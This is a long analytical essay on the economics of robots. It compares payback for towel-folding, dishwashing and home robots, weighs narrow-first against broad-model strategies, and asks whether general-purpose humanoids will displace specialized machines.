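hours needed per week = (price ÷ payback period + yearly service) ÷ (52 × (labour cost per hour − cost of help per hour replaced))

"Help" means the time people spend assisting the robot, on site or remotely. Judging by the wages above, labour costs about $23 an hour in full, including taxes, benefits and hiring. That is less than the $30 used in earlier examples, so paybacks for these two jobs are longer than those examples imply.

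The remaining inputs are guesses. Both business robots cost $120,000 installed and $8,000 a year to service, and the buyers want their money back in two years. Help costs $3 per hour of work replaced in the laundry and $8 in the restaurant, where the objects vary more and someone has to respond at once during a rush. The home robot costs $8,000, the same as Weave's. Its owner values an hour at $15, accepts a five-year payback and pays $5 for remote help per hour of work replaced, through the price or a fee.

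The next table gives the hours each robot needs in four cases. The first row shows the work one robot could realistically replace. For the laundry, this is the most the robot can do at Gobano's measured speed, running 18 hours a day, six days a week.

| Worker-hours per week | Laundry | Restaurant | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work one robot could replace at a typical site | 73 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Needed now | 65 | 87 | 3.1 |
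| Needed with a tenth of the failures | 58 | 59 | 2.1 |
| Needed at half the price | 37 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Needed with both improvements | 32 | 33 | 1.1 |

On these assumptions, only the laundry is a good customer now. The restaurant robot needs two and a half times as much work as a typical kitchen has, so it suits busy kitchens that never close, which is where Armstrong's robot has been running.

Greater reliability helps the restaurant far more than the laundry. If the robots failed a tenth as often, and help therefore cost a tenth as much, the restaurant robot would need a third fewer hours of work and the laundry robot only about 11% fewer. The two would then need almost the same number of hours, though most restaurants still wouldn't have that much work. Halving the price would help both businesses by the same percentage, so the laundry would stay ahead.

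With both improvements, a typical restaurant has just enough dishes to justify a robot, and restaurants become the better market because there are many more of them. All the laundries together would use about 7,000 robots at three each, while restaurants would use 118,000 if half of them bought one. An average household would still have slightly too little laundry to justify a home robot, although a family with a lot of laundry would have enough.

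The small number of laundries is another reason for caution. The earlier break-even example assumed 50,000 suitable laundries, about twenty times the number of linen and uniform sites. A maker that spent $15 million on development and earned $30,000 on each robot would have to sell 500, or 7% of the 7,000 needed to supply every site, which is achievable. But if each robot lasted five years, even a maker that supplied every site would sell only 1,400 a year. Sales to other countries, and to hotels and hospitals that do their own washing, would add to this.

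Local wages can matter as much as the robot's price. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* reports that a tenth of laundry workers earn $13.19 an hour or less and a tenth earn $20.77 or more. If other employment costs add the same 40% or so, the laundry robot needs about 50 hours of work a week at the high wage and about 85 at the low one, which is more than one robot can do. A company should therefore sell to high-wage laundries first. Rising wages also help the company. Wagedex calculates from government data that median pay for these workers rose 44.1% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation.

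Laundries also fit Moore's idea of a first market. They share a trade press and a trade association, and the 50 largest linen supply firms take about 72% of that industry's revenue, according to Vertical IQ's *Linen Supply Services*. A few satisfied customers could make a robot known throughout the industry, but a few dissatisfied ones could end the business. A company that starts with folding towels could also move on to napkins, gowns and bath mats for the same customers, reusing its sales and support operations and much of its engineering.

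### Homes or businesses first

The comparison favours businesses for reasons that go beyond these three tasks. A business site can keep one robot busy on one repeated job for most of the week, and somebody there already counts the wages. Xia expects robots to spread first in light manufacturing, logistics and food preparation, where many people already do structured work at fixed stations and the return is clear. (Anvil concentrates on light industrial customers, so he has an interest in that view.)

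Heavy use also helps the maker find faults sooner. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 running hours. A robot in a laundry that runs 108 hours a week will probably show it within about nine weeks. A robot in a home that runs two hours a week would take almost ten years, so the maker would need more than 50 homes to find the fault as quickly. The maker would also have to visit or support all of those homes, each with a different table, lighting and basket of clothes.

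Homes have advantages that the hours table leaves out. A householder can buy a robot without a pilot project, a safety review or head-office approval, and will forgive a bad fold more easily than a laundry will. Xia expects home robots to begin with single-purpose machines, and told Asplund that he would pay $3,000 for one that folded half his laundry well. At $15 an hour, the machine would save him about $390 a year and take nearly eight years to pay for itself. He says he has been steeped in technology for a decade, and Moore would class him as an early adopter. Sales to such people could fund a first version, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what their neighbours would pay.

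The Roomba shows that starting with homes can work, but it was cheap, did a job that takes little precision and needed no one on standby to help it. An $8,000 folding robot that relies on remote helpers has none of these advantages. A company that wants to reach homes eventually could start with shops that wash and fold customers' clothes, where the garments are as varied as a household's and the robot can work all day.

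### Demand that no table predicts

A serious objection to this kind of analysis is that it measures only the work people do today, while some demand appears after a product exists. Jones writes that the Roomba's success soon exceeded the dreams of everyone involved, even though the team had studied its market with some care. Xia was surprised that most of Anvil's customers were companies that combine someone else's AI model with a robot body and sell the result to one industry. A table of hours and wages would also have undervalued the da Vinci surgical robot, because it replaces no one.

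The Roomba supports the objection less than it appears to. Even if it saved only 21 minutes a week, as in the earlier example, a $199 robot would have paid for itself in about nine months, so it would have passed the payback calculation. That calculation would not have predicted how many people would buy one. Such calculations are more useful for rejecting a product whose price is many times its value than for choosing between products that pass.

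Charging a few customers for a rough version and seeing what they do is a more reliable test than asking people what they want. Members of the Roomba's focus group halved the price they would pay just after watching the robot clean. McCormick and Beard argue that a company learns from each paid installation which jobs its robots can do and where they break down. By January 2026, Standard Bots had more than 300 robots with customers and revenue running at $24 million a year. If the robot cannot yet work alone, a remote operator can steer it during the trial, as long as the customer knows. The company can then test demand before it has solved the hardest engineering problems.

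Such a trial can be small. If ten laundries pay for three months and none renews, the true renewal rate among similar laundries is very unlikely to be above 26%, because at that rate there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the ten renewed. The company would have paid for ten robots, which it can use again.

The company should charge its first customer full price. Moore advises against discounts at this stage because a lower price does not make a new product less risky for the buyer, and Lenny's Newsletter notes that it may increase the risk if the seller cuts back on support. A laundry that pays $500 a month for a $3,500 service has not shown that it would pay the full price.

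Trials are biased because the customers who volunteer are usually the ones most interested in new technology. Harvest's 30 farms were real customers, but the rest of the market was still slow to buy. A founder learns more from a second group of buyers who signed up because someone in the first group recommended the robot than from doubling the size of the first group.

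## Does a narrow robot lead to a more general one?

Some companies choose a first task only as a step towards a robot that does many. Evan Beard of Standard Bots argues that selling narrow robots is the fastest way to build a general one. The alternative, which he calls the "giant leap", is to work in the laboratory until a robot can walk into any room and do what it is told.

### Beard's argument

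The January 2026 essay by McCormick and Beard makes five claims:

1. **Jobs lie on a continuous scale of variability.** At one end, a robot repeats the same motion for years. At the other is a McDonald's worker, who switches between burgers, fries, the till and cleaning every few minutes. Most paid work falls in between.
2. **A model needs data from the same robot doing the actual job.** It copes with variation inside the range of its training examples and fails outside it. A robot trained to fold shirts can fold them on a new table but can't stack towels.
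3. **Customers will pay for robots that still make mistakes.** They therefore pay for the data too. The most useful recordings come from the moments when the robot fails and a remote operator takes over.
4. **Skills carry over between similar jobs.** A robot that has learned to feel for the slot of a screw can soon do other jobs that involve screws.
5. **A company that widens its range this way will reach general usefulness before one that stays in the laboratory.**

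Beard has a commercial interest in this view, since customers who accept it buy his arms. He also has ties to the other side through Lachy Groom, a close friend who heads Physical Intelligence and led an early investment round in Standard Bots. Beard says he is "decently confident" in his approach, but not fully.

Standard Bots sells a general arm, not a single-purpose appliance. Customers train the arm for different jobs, so the company's data cover varied work in hundreds of factories. A company that sells only towel folders would also have paying customers, but nearly all its data would show towels. Beard's argument therefore supports using general hardware for many narrow tasks better than it supports a company with one product.

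### Are the steps between jobs small?

Beard cites the revenue of conventional robot makers, such as about $6 billion a year at FANUC, as evidence that simple jobs pay. The revenue supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the next harder job is always achievable, or that it pays.

A job can also vary in several ways at once, as Beard recognizes. A towel-folding robot that moves on to hospital gowns has to handle new objects in the same laundry. If it moves to a home, it has to handle new objects in a new room with children within reach. By the earlier estimates, a typical home also has only a third of the work needed to justify the robot.

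One of Beard's own examples both supports and weakens his claim. A farm asked Standard Bots for a robot to take cows' temperatures with a rectal thermometer, a job people do by hand. Beard would never have thought of this job, and he estimates that it could use a thousand robots. But the robot would need a flexible gripper, a camera pointed at the cow's face, and a model trained on the reactions of hundreds of cows, because the cow's face shows when to slow down. Experience with screws would help little with most of these requirements.

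### What the Toyota comparison implies

The most careful test of broad training data is the Toyota Research Institute comparison that Epoch AI cites, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team trained general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of its own and some public data. It then tuned copies to individual tasks and compared each with a model trained from scratch on that task alone. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, and the scorers did not know which model was controlling the robot.

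On tasks that the broad data already included, the tuned model was clearly better on two of three real tasks and three of sixteen simulated ones. When the team changed the conditions after training, the tuned model was clearly better on ten of the sixteen. Without tuning, the general model never clearly beat the single-task model in eight real-world comparisons and did worse in three. (The team later found a data-processing error that may have held the untuned model back.)

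Broad training helped most with learning new tasks. In simulation, the tuned model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a single-task model trained from scratch. In a real-world test, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task model with all of them, and the single-task model never finished the task.

A company whose data cover one task should therefore probably start from someone else's broad model and tune it. Collecting its own broad data would be worthwhile only if it planned to add many tasks. If a new task takes 100 hours of demonstrations from scratch and 30 hours with a broad model, the company saves 70 hours per task and would need about 24 new tasks to recover 1,700 hours of collection. A laundry-robot company that plans to add napkins, gowns and bath mats has only three new tasks.

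The same experiment suggests that data from a single task will help little with other tasks. The team trained models on a quarter, half and all of its own tasks, and then on all of them plus the public data. When the models had only 15% of the usual demonstrations of a new task, each increase in broad data improved their performance. Even the smallest set probably held more than a hundred tasks, so a company that only folds towels would have data on far fewer tasks than the team tested.

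A company with a huge number of towel recordings may still stay ahead on towels, because broad data mattered less when demonstrations of the new task were plentiful. The experiment doesn't show how far ahead, because the team chose tasks hard enough to bring success rates to around 50%, and improving a robot from 99% to 99.9% may need different data.

### Narrow data in a broad model

Physical Intelligence has since tested adding a narrow company's recordings to the training of a broad model. Weave Robotics, which runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat, reports in Physical Intelligence (2026) that this cut missed grasps by 42% and remote interventions by half, compared with only tuning the model afterwards. Ultra, which makes robots that pack online orders, got higher throughput in the same way.

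Both companies measured the gain on the job that supplied the data. Weave's recordings made the robot better at folding laundry, but this doesn't show that they would help a robot load a dishwasher.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matched the company's specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It did so partly by training on recordings the specialists had produced during practice. So narrow robots can help build a more general one, at least when one company has several of them and a broad model to train on their recordings.

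The new model also weakens Beard's claim, made three months earlier, that the data must come from the same robot. He had estimated that data from mismatched hardware are 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, using folding data from a much smaller robot and no recordings of the industrial arms folding anything. It succeeded as often as expert remote operators who knew folding well but were trying it on those arms for the first time, which is a low standard for a laundry.

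### What customers' robots teach

A fleet of working robots can produce a lot of recordings, but getting variety is harder. If Standard Bots' 300 robots each run 40 hours a week, they log 12,000 hours a week and reach 100,000 hours in about eight weeks. 300 towel-folding robots working the same hours would reach that total just as fast, but nearly all their recordings would be alike.

Failures are rarer and more informative, as Beard says, but a better product has fewer of them. On the earlier estimate, Gobano's towel folder fails about 14 times in an 18-hour shift, so 300 such robots would produce 4,200 failures a day. If the failure rate fell tenfold, they would produce 420. The company would then have to take on harder work to keep learning quickly.

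Beard's plan also depends on how fast failures decline. He considers 95% success good enough for the first day, because remote operators can fix the remaining 5%, and says that Standard Bots brings failures close to zero within weeks. For a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day, 95% success means 50 failures a day. If each failure takes an operator six minutes and failures fall steadily to almost none over 30 working days, the operators spend about 75 hours, which costs $2,250 at $30 an hour. If failures stay at 50 a day, the operators cost $37,500 a year, more than the customer is likely to save by using the robot.

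The only evidence that failures fall this fast is Beard's own statement. Miso's Flippy shows that years of paid use don't guarantee growth.

### Building the broad model first

Physical Intelligence wants to create a model "that will control any robot to do any task". It argues that a company with a good idea for a robot shouldn't have to solve perception and movement itself, just as someone who builds an app doesn't have to train a language model. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence accepts that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need "an entire company". But it writes that if each of those companies also has to develop the robot's intelligence from scratch, "the challenges become insurmountable".

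Its main evidence is that π0.7 can combine skills it learned separately. The robot had no demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but when asked to do it, it completed part of the job after some false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used those spoken instructions to train a planning model, and the robot could work without the coach. The researchers searched the training data and found only two recordings of their own robots handling an air fryer. This supports training on varied data, because nobody could have planned for the result by collecting data one customer at a time, although a robot that only partly loads an air fryer is no use to anyone.

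Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company, has gone further in removing the training for each task. Its S1 model watches a video of a task and then attempts it. Skild AI stresses that one set of weights produced all its examples: "No fine-tuning, no post-training." To test the idea, Skild trained two models on the same 100,000 hours of data and gave one of them videos and the other written instructions. eesel AI's *Skild AI S1* gives the results, for tasks that take four to eight minutes:

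| | Prompted with a video | Prompted with text |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 96% | 89% |
| Tasks not seen in training | 66% | 9% |

According to The Rundown AI, another developer, Generalist, reported that its GEN-1.5 model averaged 59% success on ten short, simple tasks after receiving 3 to 12 seconds of one demonstration.

These results count against the strict form of Beard's claim, because a robot that succeeds in 66% of its attempts at an unfamiliar task has learned something general. But it still fails about a third of the time, so a business would have to tune it with data from the job itself or pay people to help it. The Rundown AI points out that nobody has yet measured how much S1 saves a company that deploys it.

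Investors have put far more money into broad models than customers have. Physical Intelligence wants to raise at least $1 billion, according to a Bloomberg report from October (cited in Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Skild has raised nearly $1.7 billion since 2023 (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

But a company can build a broad model first and still have customers. Skild reported annual run-rate revenue of $100 million ten months after its launch (Popa, 2026, *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*), about four times Standard Bots' figure from the start of the year. Most of the money presumably comes from earlier software, because Skild has tested S1 at Nvidia's Houston factory but has yet to deploy it in the real world, which it plans to do by 2027 (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world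 deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*).

### How far the two strategies still differ

In practice the two sides do much the same work. At Physical Intelligence's partners, engineers record examples of a job, tune a model on them, and use the robot's mistakes to decide what to record next. Beard uses the same method. Skild's co-founder Abhinav Gupta expects the breakthrough in robotics to come one deployment at a time, according to *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026). Standard Bots trains a shared model on many customers' jobs, then shrinks it into small models for particular jobs. McCormick and Beard argue that a model's size should depend on how much the job varies, and that many valuable jobs vary little.

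The remaining disagreement is about who will have the stronger position. Beard thinks it will be the company that owns the customer relationship. If several laboratories solve general robot intelligence, he expects to buy the cheapest of their models and put it in robot arms that customers already use.

That is a sensible hedge, but newcomers can use it too. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers tune its latest models through an online service. One of them, Almond, took four days with the service to get a robot to remove rough edges from parts used in its own assembly. A towel-folding company with years of experience could face rivals who start with a rented model. If Physical Intelligence keeps data like Weave's in the models it rents out, those rivals would also benefit from the older company's data.

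### What older robot companies built next

None of the companies behind earlier successful machines has turned its narrow product into a general-purpose robot. They expanded mostly by selling more narrow machines to the same customers.

iRobot followed the Roomba with a floor washer, a gutter cleaner and a pool cleaner. It announced a lawn mower in 2019 and shelved it the next year. None of these products sold nearly as well as the Roomba. Lely, which makes milking robots, added machines that push feed towards the cows, clean manure off the barn floor and mix and deliver feed. Each is a separate machine, but the farmer and the technician are the same. Intuitive mainly found new operations for the da Vinci, and when it moved into lung biopsies in 2019 it did so with a different robot, Ion.

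Amazon came closest to building a general range of robots. After buying Kiva, it developed several robot arms and Proteus, a mobile robot that can drive among workers. Its Vulcan arm takes items from shelves brought to it by the successors of Kiva's robots. The earlier robots made Vulcan easier to develop mainly by giving it a constrained setting, rather than through shared hardware or data. Amazon could also fund this work from its other businesses, which no start-up can count on.

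These histories are weak evidence about whether data from narrow robots helps build more general ones, because most of the machines date from before robots learned much from recordings. A Roomba that bounced off walls in 2005, for example, gave its maker little data that a model could use.

Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, is a newer case of the same pattern. It made small delivery robots, and in June 2026 it launched a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes. Popa (2026) reports in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* that the humanoid runs on Physical Intelligence's AI. Driving along pavements can't have taught a robot much about packing boxes, so the company got that ability from outside.

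### Weave Robotics

Weave seems to have followed Beard's advice. Its Isaac 0 stood in one place and folded laundry. Isaac 1, which it opened for orders in July 2026, moves on wheels and also tidies rooms and makes beds. The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers* gives the price as $7,999, or $449 a month.

Weave had planned a broader robot from the start, though. Isaac 0 began as an internal prototype in the company's programme for a mobile robot, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. Weave sold this part of the planned machine early, and it then helped to pay for and train the next product.

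Some things clearly carried over. Weave had folded thousands of pounds of laundry for businesses, its recordings had halved the interventions its folding robots needed, and it already had remote operators. It also tried to keep its customers. Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* mentions that buyers of the stationary robot could later upgrade to a mobile one.

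Isaac 1 folds shirts and shorts by itself, but a person still has to steer its arms remotely, using its cameras, to fold trousers, according to IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026), a Chinese report based on New Atlas. The harder parts of tidying and making beds also need remote help. Isaac 0 was much the same, folding T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops alone but needing corrections on trousers and pillowcases. Weave has therefore added chores faster than it has reduced the need for an operator.

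Adding chores makes sense for a home robot even if it doesn't improve the data, because no home has enough of any one chore to justify the price. On the earlier estimate, a robot at this price that saved only an hour of folding a week would take over ten years to pay for itself. If it also saved 70 minutes of tidying and 42 minutes of bed-making a week, the total time saved would be worth about $2,240 a year at $15 an hour, and the robot would pay for itself in about three and a half years.

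Remote help could cancel the benefit for Weave. If an operator spends 15 minutes a day on one home at $30 an hour, the help costs about $2,700 a year. At that rate, it would use up a buyer's one-time payment of $7,999 in under three years. A subscriber has paid as much as a buyer after 18 months and keeps paying, so subscriptions are safer for Weave.

PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* reports that Weave planned to deliver the first robots in California in autumn 2026 and to reach the rest of the United States through 2027. TechRadar gave September as the expected start. As of early December, there seem to be no press reports of a customer receiving one. Because the $250 deposit is refundable, orders are weak evidence of demand until the robots arrive.

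### What carries over to the next product

The cases above suggest that what a company knows about its customers carries over more easily than the machine does.

| Asset | Next job, same customers | General-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Often enough | Rarely enough to train a broad model |
| Manufacturing skill | Mostly | Partly: motors, suppliers and testing, but a new design |
| Service network | Almost entirely | Only where the new customers are nearby |
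| Customers | Yes, if the first robot worked | Yes, if they have other jobs for it |
| Data | Useful for similar objects and movements | A small part of what the model needs |
| Body built for one job | Seldom | No |

A company that makes towel-folding robots is unlikely to earn enough from sales to develop its own general-purpose model. American linen and uniform laundries have room for about 7,000 of these robots, as estimated earlier. At a margin of $30,000 each, a maker that supplied them all would earn $210 million, a fifth of the smallest amount that Physical Intelligence hopes to raise in one round. The company can instead rent or tune another developer's model and spend its money on the hardware and service that the developer doesn't provide.

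A company can choose a body that it could reuse for other jobs before it sells its first machine. Armstrong's dishwashing robot uses general arms, so it could take on another kitchen job with new fingers and training, whereas Dishcraft's scrubber could only wash dishes. A reusable body makes every unit cost more. Suppose that ready-made arms make each towel folder $5,000 more expensive than a purpose-built mechanism. Over 500 machines, the company pays an extra $2.5 million. If designing a new body for the next job would cost $4 million, the arms are worth the extra money only if the company has at least a 63% chance of getting to that job.

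## Will general-purpose robots replace single-purpose ones?

A company that makes towel folders earns back its development cost only if laundries keep buying them. Laundries may stop once a general-purpose robot can fold towels as cheaply. How soon that happens depends partly on what general-purpose robots cost and can do today.

### General-purpose robots in late 2026

Prices for some humanoids have fallen well below the $60,000 that Holson called a very low guess. The Chinese company Unitree lists its R1 Air at $4,900, its G1 at $13,500 and its stronger H2 at $29,900, before tax and shipping, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average of about $25,000. UBTech, whose customers are mostly factories, took in about $96,000 per full-size humanoid in the first half of 2026, including services. Among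 robots for homes, the NEO humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). Weave's wheeled Isaac 1 costs $7,999.

Estimates of how many such robots companies have sold differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics counted humanoids for the first time in 2026 and found about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Its count excludes consumer and military models but includes some wheeled two-armed robots, because it does not require legs. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia put the 2025 total above 13,000. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that more than 22,000 shipped worldwide. According to 廖's *China's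 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of a Chinese industry body put the figure for China alone at over 40,000. That exceeds Counterpoint's worldwide figure of 38,000 for the first nine months, reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

Few humanoid robots do the kind of work that appliances do. Counterpoint finds that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, or about 4,000 robots in all. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is about 75 for every humanoid that would go to manufacturing and warehousing in a year at the first-half pace. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told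 Reuters that carmakers are each trying humanoids in single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers.

Some deployments are larger. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoids, says more than 1,000 of its robots work in factories in China. Galbot, which makes wheeled two-armed robots, says it has deployed more than 1,200, some of them in about 200 shops. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports both companies' figures.

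Home robots still depend heavily on people. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls 1X's NEO, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 钟 writes in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (2026) that 1X plans to use AI for some tasks and remote workers for the rest. NEO's $499 monthly subscription limits how much of this help 1X can afford. If operators cost $30 an hour, the fee would pay for about 33 minutes of their time a day, leaving nothing for the robot itself.

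### Why one design might win

Geordie Rose, co-founder and former chief executive of the general-purpose robot maker Sanctuary AI, compares robots with computer processors in the company's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*. Some early computers did a single job, such as calculating the paths of bombs. General processors were worse at any one calculation, but people preferred a computer that could do many things. The same design also sold to people who wanted different things from it. When Rose was 12, his father bought a TRS-80 computer to run spreadsheets, and Rose used it to play a game.

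Rose accepts that a specialized machine will always do its own job better than a general-purpose one. He also points out that a general-purpose robot has to cope with an unpredictable world, unlike a computer, whose world never changes. He expects specialized robots to keep an important but limited role.

RethinkX, a think tank known for forecasting technological disruption, argues in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) that stairs, tools and control panels already fit the human body, so a humanoid can work in existing buildings, learn from recordings of people, and move from a factory to a kitchen after a software update. RethinkX expects this advantage to last about a decade, after which specialized bodies may make sense again for many jobs.

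A humanlike body helps a robot most where there are stairs and hand tools. Laundries and warehouses usually have flat floors, and RethinkX concedes that wheels may be cheaper there. Recordings of people folding towels could also help train a two-armed robot without legs.

Producing one design in large numbers should make it cheaper. If a robot's cost falls by 15% each time total production doubles, a general robot costs 29% as much at a million units as at 5,000. If cost is also proportional to the number of joints, a general robot with 40 joints and a million units produced could cost about as much as a specialized one with 12 joints and 5,000 units produced. But the specialized robot's maker can often buy the same mass-produced parts. Knuhtsen told Schneider that actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, make up 50–70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a specialized robot could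 share much of the saving.

One robot could also do several jobs that are each too small to justify a robot of their own. Suppose a hotel needs 18 worker-hours of folding and 18 of dishwasher loading each week, and pays $23 an hour for labour. On the earlier assumptions, a single-purpose robot for either job costs $120,000, lasts five years and needs $8,000 of service a year. It would cost $34 for each worker-hour it replaced, not counting the cost of any human help it needed.

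Now suppose the hotel buys a general-purpose robot for $30,000, it lasts three years, and service costs $4,000 a year. If it works at a third of a person's speed for 18 hours a day, six days a week, it can do both jobs for about $7.50 per worker-hour. Human help adds $8, for a total of $15.50, which is less than the $23 labour cost. The calculation assumes that the robot does both jobs acceptably, which no robot at this price has yet been shown to do in ordinary use.

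### Why specialized machines might survive

Romain Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, asks whether you would rather have a dishwasher or a humanoid wash your dishes, and compares a $1,000 dishwasher with humanoids costing $50,000 to $250,000. Each extra joint, sensor and actuator adds to a robot's cost. The humanoid NEO has 25 degrees of freedom in each hand, counting the wrist, none of which a dishwasher needs. Moulin heads Exotec, which sells specialized warehouse robots, so he gains if buyers reject humanoids.

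Humanoids have become much cheaper since Moulin wrote, but even NEO costs 20 times as much as the dishwasher in his comparison. That comparison leaves out the work of loading the dishwasher, which a humanoid could also do.

Moulin also argues that once humanoids worked as well as people, warehouse owners would still want goods to move faster and would probably buy machines designed for that. But he thinks humanoids may make sense in homes and other places where tasks vary, and he expects their prices to fall dramatically within a decade.

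High-volume work most strongly supports his view. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that a car assembly line can repay its cost in under two years, and that 50 industrial robots can do the work of 200 people at a 73% lower cost per job. They have no obvious reason to favour these machines, since they also call general-purpose robots "an inevitability". If a worker costs $30 an hour, the industrial robots cost about $8.10 per worker-hour. To match that, a general-purpose robot working at a third of human speed could cost at most $2.70 per hour of running. The $30,000 robot in the hotel example costs about $2.50 an hour without human help, leaving 20 cents to pay for 24 seconds of a person's time. It would also have to be strong enough to handle car parts.

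Better AI makes specialized robots cheaper too. The consultancy BCG, which advises companies on automation, puts setup and re-engineering at about 75% of the total cost of a traditional robot installation. *How Physical AI Is Reshaping Robotics Today* (Buchner, Kleinhans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that newer software can cut these costs by up to half. An owner could then adapt a robot to a new product much more cheaply, even if the robot still does only one job.

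### What happened to computer processors

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth (2021) show in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* why general processors largely but not completely displaced specialized chips. For decades, sales of general processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. A specialized chip could do one kind of calculation much faster, but its buyers had to cover the whole cost of designing it, and general processors soon caught up.

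A simplified version of their model gives the length of the specialized chip's lead:

lead in years = ln(advantage) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement of the general machine)

In the early 2000s, the performance per dollar of general processors improved by about 48% a year. A specialized chip with twice the performance at the same price would have lost its lead in 1.8 years. From 2008 to 2013 the improvement was only about 8% a year, and the same chip would have kept its lead for nine years.

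Thompson and Spanuth's full model also includes the cost of designing the chip. They find that a chip twice as fast as a general processor would have had to sell about a million units to be worthwhile when general processors were improving at the faster rate, and about 81,000 at the slower rate. For a chip 100 times as fast, the figures are 83,000 and 15,000. Specialized chips for graphics and AI spread as general processors improved more slowly. The processor comparison therefore supports Rose only while general robots improve quickly.

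Robots differ from chips in two ways that favour specialized designs. Making an extra copy of a chip costs little compared with designing it, so buyers of a general chip hardly pay for the parts they don't use, whereas every buyer of a general robot pays for all its joints. The maker of a specialized robot also needs fewer sales to recover its development costs. The towel folder in the earlier example could recover $15 million with 500 sales, while a specialized chip needs thousands.

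### One robot or several appliances at home

The table describes a household that either does all its chores by hand or buys three appliances. The dishwasher's price is from Moulin, and the time savings for robot vacuums and washing machines are from the earlier examples. The other figures are assumptions.

| Chore | Hours a week by hand | Appliance | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing dishes | 5.0 | Dishwasher, $1,000 | 1.5 |
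| Washing clothes | 4.0 | Washing machine, $800 | 0.7 |
| Vacuuming | 1.0 | Robot vacuum, $500 | 0.65 |
| Folding clothes | 1.0 | None | 1.0 |
| Tidying and making beds | 1.9 | None | 1.9 |
| Total | 12.9 | $2,300 | 5.75 |

The appliances save about seven hours a week for $2,300. A general robot that did all the remaining chores would save another 5.75 hours a week, worth about $4,500 a year at $15 an hour. A household that wanted its money back in five years could pay up to $22,400 for it. If the robot needed 15 minutes of remote help a day at $30 an hour, that limit would fall to about $8,700. Weave's $7,999 robot would then be barely worth buying if it could do all these chores, and NEO would cost too much.

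A household that had to choose between the robot and the three appliances would choose the robot if it cost less than about $24,700 without remote help, or $11,000 with it. But the household would usually be better off with both, because washing dishes by hand wears out the robot, and a dishwasher does the same work cheaply.

Suppose a general-purpose robot costs $20,000, lasts 10,000 working hours and does housework at a third of a person's speed. It then costs $2 per hour of use. Doing all 12.9 weekly hours of chores by hand would take the robot about 39 hours a week and wear it out in five years. With the three appliances, it would work 17 hours a week and last 11 years, if nothing else broke.

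The household should give up an appliance only when the robot can replace it for less money:

robot price at which an appliance stops being worthwhile = appliance cost per year × robot's lifetime hours ÷ robot hours the appliance saves per year

| Appliance | Cost per year | Robot hours saved per year | Give it up if the robot costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine, 10-year life | $80 | 515 | $1,600 |
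| Dishwasher, 10-year life | $100 | 546 | $1,800 |
| Robot vacuum, 5-year life | $100 | 55 | $18,300 |
| $8,000 folding robot, 5-year life | $1,600 | 156 | $103,000 |

A household with a $20,000 general-purpose robot would still keep its dishwasher, its washing machine and, by a small margin, its robot vacuum, because they are cheap and save many hours. It would not buy a folding robot, which is expensive and saves only an hour a week.

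A faster robot could replace more of them. If it worked as fast as a person, each of these limits would triple, and a robot costing less than about $5,500 could replace the dishwasher. The same would happen if the robot wore out with time rather than use, because its spare hours would then cost nothing.

### A laundry with one big job

An industrial laundry has enough folding to keep a robot busy for most of the week. On the earlier assumptions, one towel folder replaces 73 worker-hours a week. Its hardware and service cost about $8.40 per worker-hour replaced, and human help adds $3, for a total of $11.40. The $30,000 general robot from the hotel example would cost $15.50 per worker-hour, so the laundry would choose the towel folder.

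The difference comes entirely from human help. If the general robot needed as little help as the towel folder, it would cost $10.50 per worker-hour, and the laundry would choose it. Its price has to fall to about $35,000 if it needs $3 of help per worker-hour, and to about $7,300 if it needs $8.

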